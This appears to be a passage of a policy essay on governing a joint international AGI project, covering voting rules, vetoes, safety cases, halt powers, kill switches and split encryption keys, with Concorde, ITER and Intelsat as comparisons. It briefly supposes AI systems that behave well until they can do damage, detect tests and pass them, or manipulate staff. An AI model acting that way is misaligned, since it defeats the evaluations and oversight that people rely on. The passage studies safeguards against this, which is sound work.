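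The states in good standing might have no votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive, which suggests that a state given free shares without joining would have no say. If their 10 points were also left out of the count, the United States would have two thirds of the votes whenever companies held at least 12 of the 23 points. Amending the treaty also takes two thirds, so a government that could release a model alone could also rewrite the release rule.

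The founders' clause in MacAskill's summary would prevent this. Two thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block a release. The four founders important to the chip supply, including the Netherlands and Japan, could together block one. Including this clause in the final treaty would therefore matter much more than shifting a few points of equity between groups.

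Neither version defines deployment. If the project counted using a new model in its own research as development, approval would need only a simple majority, which the United States holds by itself. The partners might then be able to veto selling a model but not using it inside the project.

### Whether any member would want to wait

A veto delays a release only if a member with enough votes wants to wait. Suppose releasing a system a year early would earn the project 100 in profit, while waiting would spare the world 200 of expected harm. Leaving aside the other benefits, the world should wait. But suppose each government counts only its share of the profit and its own citizens' share of the harm. The United States would gain 52 from early release and, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, lose 8. The other eight founders, with about 5 per cent, would together gain 15 and lose 10,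 so all nine might vote for release.

States outside the founding group have about 91 per cent of the world's people. If they held only the 10 points reserved for good standing, they would gain 10 and lose 182. They have by far the most reason to wait, but 10 points are too few to block a release in any row of the table.

The partners' veto would matter more if the danger were greater. Suppose waiting would prevent 400 of harm worldwide. By releasing early, the eight other founders would together lose 20 and gain 15, so they would probably want to wait. The United States would lose 16 and gain 52, so it would still want to release early, but the founders' clause would let the partners stop it. The project could make them more willing to do so by paying them a fixed return whether or not it released a system, but they would then have less reason to invest.

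In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about such a project since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve misalignment. If customers refused to pay for misaligned systems, developers would have some financial reason to be cautious. This could work well for faults that customers notice, but not for a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

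A veto can also stop a release that is based on a mistaken estimate of the risk. In the earlier illustration of the unilateralist's curse, each developer had about an 11 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a system whose true risk was 20 per cent. If nine founders estimated the risk independently in the same way, the chance that the United States and at least five partners would wrongly favour release would be less than one in 10,000. The same rule would sometimes block a good release. At a true risk of 5 per cent, the founders would approve release about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a single developer.

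Real founders' estimates would not be independent, because they would all read the same test results from the same contractor, and a system that deceived one government's experts would probably deceive the others. Requiring six founders to agree therefore protects the project from one reckless government much better than from a mistake they all share.

### Concorde and the cost of leaving

States that join a project may later want to stop it. Britain found it very difficult to stop Concorde, the supersonic airliner it built with France. The two governments signed a treaty on 29 November 1962, which the UK Government presented to Parliament as the *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963). Its seven articles divide the work, spending and sales equally, but none lets either country withdraw.

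Britain and France were rivals as well as partners in developing Concorde. British ministers expected development to cost £150–170 million, according to the Institute of Contemporary British History's *Concorde Revisited* (2002). In it, Sir Peter Baldwin, an official in the Cabinet's secretariat, recalled that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone".

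Cancelling Concorde would have been cheap at first. In a note of June 1964, an official estimated that total spending by the end of that year would be no more than £30–50 million, of which Britain would have to write off half (The National Archives, 1964). But the official thought Concorde had become too much a symbol of modernisation to drop.

A new Labour government took office in October 1964 and wanted to cancel Concorde, Britain's joint airliner project with France. Its lawyers advised that France would win a case at the international court in The Hague, where damages might reach £200 million. On 20 January 1965 the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told the Commons that Britain would stand by the treaty and that its share of the cost of finishing the project would be at least £140 million (Hansard, 1965). *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) explains that ministers came to believe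 cancelling was likely to cost more than continuing. The damages would have been a new expense, so ministers were not committing the sunk cost fallacy.

Jenkins later heard strong but unverifiable hints that France had been about to give in. He believed that the French had serious doubts and that a private approach could almost certainly have ended the project. But Handel Davies, a British official who spoke to his French counterpart at the time, had no doubt that French officials would have gone to court. If Jenkins was right, two governments continued a project that neither much wanted, partly because Britain announced its doubts so clumsily that France felt obliged to defend the project. Members of an AGI project might also hide their doubts for fear of looking weak or losing influence.

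The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* reports that after the first prototype appeared in December 1967, the British Cabinet favoured immediate withdrawal but again thought the treaty with France made it impossible. The United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner in 1971, which removed an important rival. In 1973 a parliamentary committee criticised the decision to take the project to completion in one stage, with no points at which a government could withdraw. By early 1974 British and French officials had concluded that the market had virtually disappeared. The governments still agreed that July to finish the 16 production aircraft already in hand, and passenger services began in January 1976.

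According to Hansard (1982), the manufacturers' development costs came to £1,126 million, split almost equally between the two countries. Hansard (2003) puts the British government's total spending at £1,358 million before receipts. Both figures are in the prices of the time, so inflation accounts for some of the increase.

This is good evidence that a treaty can keep governments in a project they want to leave. But Concorde's makers took 13 years to bring it into service and flew about 5,500 hours of tests, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747. A project committed to finishing an aircraft could still test it carefully, at least when test flights could reveal most of the dangers.

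Like Concorde, a joint AGI project would have national prestige, large shared costs and probably a binding treaty. Its product would be much more valuable, so members would have more reason to finish. Forethought's draft treaty contains no terms for leaving. Break points before each large training run would let members leave without paying damages, but the most cautious voters could be the ones who leave. If the four chip countries resigned from Intelsat for AGI in protest at a proposed release, the remaining five founders would need only four votes to approve it.

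### ITER and delay without caution

Joint projects can also be extremely slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When they signed the agreement in November 2006, they expected to build the reactor for about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. In 2024, with the estimated cost above €20 billion, its managers proposed starting research operations in 2034 and using the full fusion fuel in 2039.

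ITER's members contribute most of their share as parts instead of money. This gives each country's industry some work, but factories around the world must make large components that fit together almost perfectly. In 2022 engineers found that joints in the reactor vessel did not line up properly and that cooling pipes had cracked. Repairing components that had already been delivered delayed the project, as did the pandemic and poor management.

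ITER's members fell behind schedule while trying to build the reactor. They were not holding back a finished one to make it safer. They also had no profits to lose by waiting, because ITER is an experiment that will not sell electricity. The members of an AGI project would lose far more by waiting once they had a working system.

Like ITER, a joint AGI project would involve many governments and committees, and it might also distribute work for political reasons. MacAskill proposes reducing these problems by hiring existing AI companies. If the project were still slow, much of the delay would come before it had an AGI to study. Rivals could catch up during that time, leaving the project less time to test the finished system.

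One of ITER's delays did result from an outside regulator's caution. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let assembly go past an agreed checkpoint until ITER answered its questions, including some about radiation. The regulator received no share of the project's results and had the legal authority to enforce its decision. A joint AGI project could accept a similar regulator, but its members would have to give that regulator power over their own investment.

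### Intelsat and the veto that weakened after 60 days

The original Intelsat is the closest of these projects to MacAskill's, since he based his plan on it. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. According to Forethought's history, fourteen kinds of important decisions required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States needed some European support.

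On several of these matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, that protection lasted only 60 days. If the members had not agreed by then, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States could wait 60 days and go ahead with their votes and none from Europe.

The 60-day clause made sense for a satellite network that all the members wanted to use soon, and in practice they made most decisions unanimously. For AGI, the same clause would treat a disagreement about safety as an obstacle that should disappear with time. MacAskill's draft has no such clause, but impatient members could add one with two thirds of the votes.

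Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat's system, had raised $200 million from investors (about $2 billion today) and contracted for the first satellite before the other countries joined. The United States might likewise bring a nearly finished model to an AGI project. Its partners would then have to decide whether to stop a release that an American contractor had already prepared.

Intelsat's partners gained much more influence in 1973, when new agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent. By then the network had been operating worldwide for more than three years. MacAskill's permanent agreement could similarly come up to five years after AGI, when the project might already have made its most dangerous decisions. This is the most worrying of the three comparisons because an AGI project, like Intelsat, would have a dominant member, a private contractor and a commercial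 purpose.

### A safety case before each stage

Besides choosing who votes, a project can require evidence before a vote. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards for an AGI project run by the American government, without arguing that there should be one. Most of these safeguards would also suit a joint project.

She would require the technical staff to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. They would have to present one before each of four steps: the main training run, further training, internal use, and giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power. If they could not make the case, the project would not take that step.

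This would mainly counter the momentum of a launch date, which can leave doubters having to prove that something is wrong, as happened before the *Challenger* launch. It would also cover internal deployment, which MacAskill's release rule may miss. His draft treaty describes a safe model as one that has undergone extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control, but sets no limit on that risk. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's board to set one. She cites American nuclear rules, under which a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

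Nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence for AGI. Suppose the board required the chance of a disastrous failure to be below 1 in 1,000 each time the system did a certain task. If tests were a fair sample of real use, about 3,000 tests without a failure would support that claim with 95 per cent confidence. But a system that could tell when it was being tested could pass all 3,000 and still fail in real use. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases for much more advanced models are not possible today, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Instead of pausing, members who wanted a release might lower the standard until the staff could meet it.

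### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a civilian board of technical experts judge the safety case and make decisions that bind the project. The staff would need the board's permission to train a model with more computing power than before, or to use one internally for research. Irreversible decisions would require more than a simple majority.

She contrasts this with the American board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints its five members, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but need not follow them. Her board could stop the project even if its managers objected.

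A board whose decisions were binding would separate the people who want a system from the people who decide whether it is ready. This would help when governments want military power as well as when members want profit. The board would also receive estimates from a team whose only job was to measure the project's total risk. In the earlier example, where ten teams each found a small risk, this separate team would calculate the combined risk.

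The weakness is that governments could appoint qualified board members who already favour release, since experts disagree greatly about AI risk and many leading machine-learning researchers have never worked on the worst dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that concern about rivals might influence members' judgement even if their task were purely technical. A joint project could let states with no shares appoint some members, since their citizens would face most of the danger and receive little of the profit, but the founders would have to be willing to give those states real power.

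### Pauses and protected dissent

The board would meet only at set points, and a danger might appear between them. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately by contacting one designated person, who would have no contact with the model and so could not be manipulated by it. The staff member might have to justify the halt within an hour. If managers thought the threat credible, the matter would reach the board within several more hours. Similarly, any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

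This would reduce the pressure to keep to a schedule, because a junior engineer would not have to persuade a manager before stopping a run. It would work best for sudden, visible faults. Longer halts need approval from increasingly senior people, so an engineer with a vague but serious doubt might stop the run for an hour and then fail to convince anyone. Someone who wants the project to fail could also use the power to halt runs as a means of sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could instead only request a halt, but that would be slower in an emergency.

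Employees would raise less urgent doubts through a dissent channel modelled on a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. An employee of the AGI project could remain anonymous by having someone else present the case, and could appeal if the panel rejected it. This would help people in the position of Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos.

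Legal protection for these employees would be uncertain. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether a danger exists. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Employees have sometimes faced retaliation at agencies that prohibit it, and anonymity offers little protection when only three people could have known about a fault. A joint project with sites in nine countries would also need all nine governments to protect the same employees.

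### Kill switches and divided keys

These safeguards depend on members obeying the project's rules. The government with the most computers on its territory might seize them instead. To guard against this, MacAskill would put half the data centres in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches for them.

This would reduce one powerful member's temptation to deploy the system for its own purposes, but it would not help if all the members wanted to release too early. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept it. If each founder could use the switch alone, the project would depend on its most fearful member. If each founder had a 5 per cent chance of using it wrongly in a given year, there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one did so that year.

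Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres disconnected from outside networks for security, but she points out that this would rule out a remote shutdown device. Foreign leaders would then need trusted people on site, and the host government could remove them.

A milder version, which MacAskill credits to Lukas Finnveden, would let each founder destroy only its own chips. If the eight partners split their half equally, each could destroy about 6 per cent of the project's computing power. That might be enough to protest a broken agreement, but the United States would still have its half.

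MacAskill would also encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founding states. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each state receives a different point on the line. Any two states could combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one state alone could learn nothing about it. A more complicated curve can require six points instead of two.

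Dividing the model's keys among the founders would turn their clause from a promise into a technical barrier. Unlike MacAskill's release rule, this arrangement would not require American consent, since any six founders could combine their pieces. But it would protect a stored model much better than one in use, because the project has to unlock a model to test it or use it for research, and whoever controls the computers at that moment might copy it.

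### Training models without selling them

All these safeguards would be easier to maintain if the project gained less from a release. One proposal would let many companies adapt and sell a single project's models. A stricter version, raised in the debate over Davidson and Hadshar's paper, would bar the project from doing almost anything except training the basic models and assessing their catastrophic risks. The project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

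The way the project was funded would determine how much this reduced the pressure for profit. If the companies earned $50 billion a month from a new model and passed a fifth of that to the project, each month of delay would cost the project $10 billion. If governments gave it a fixed budget instead, it would lose no income by waiting, though it might want an impressive result to show before the next budget was set. Either way, the companies could lobby the project's member governments for a quick release.

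The project could still develop AI systems that do AI research. It would need them to improve its next models, and could use them without selling anything. A misaligned system might therefore be working inside the project before any company received a copy.
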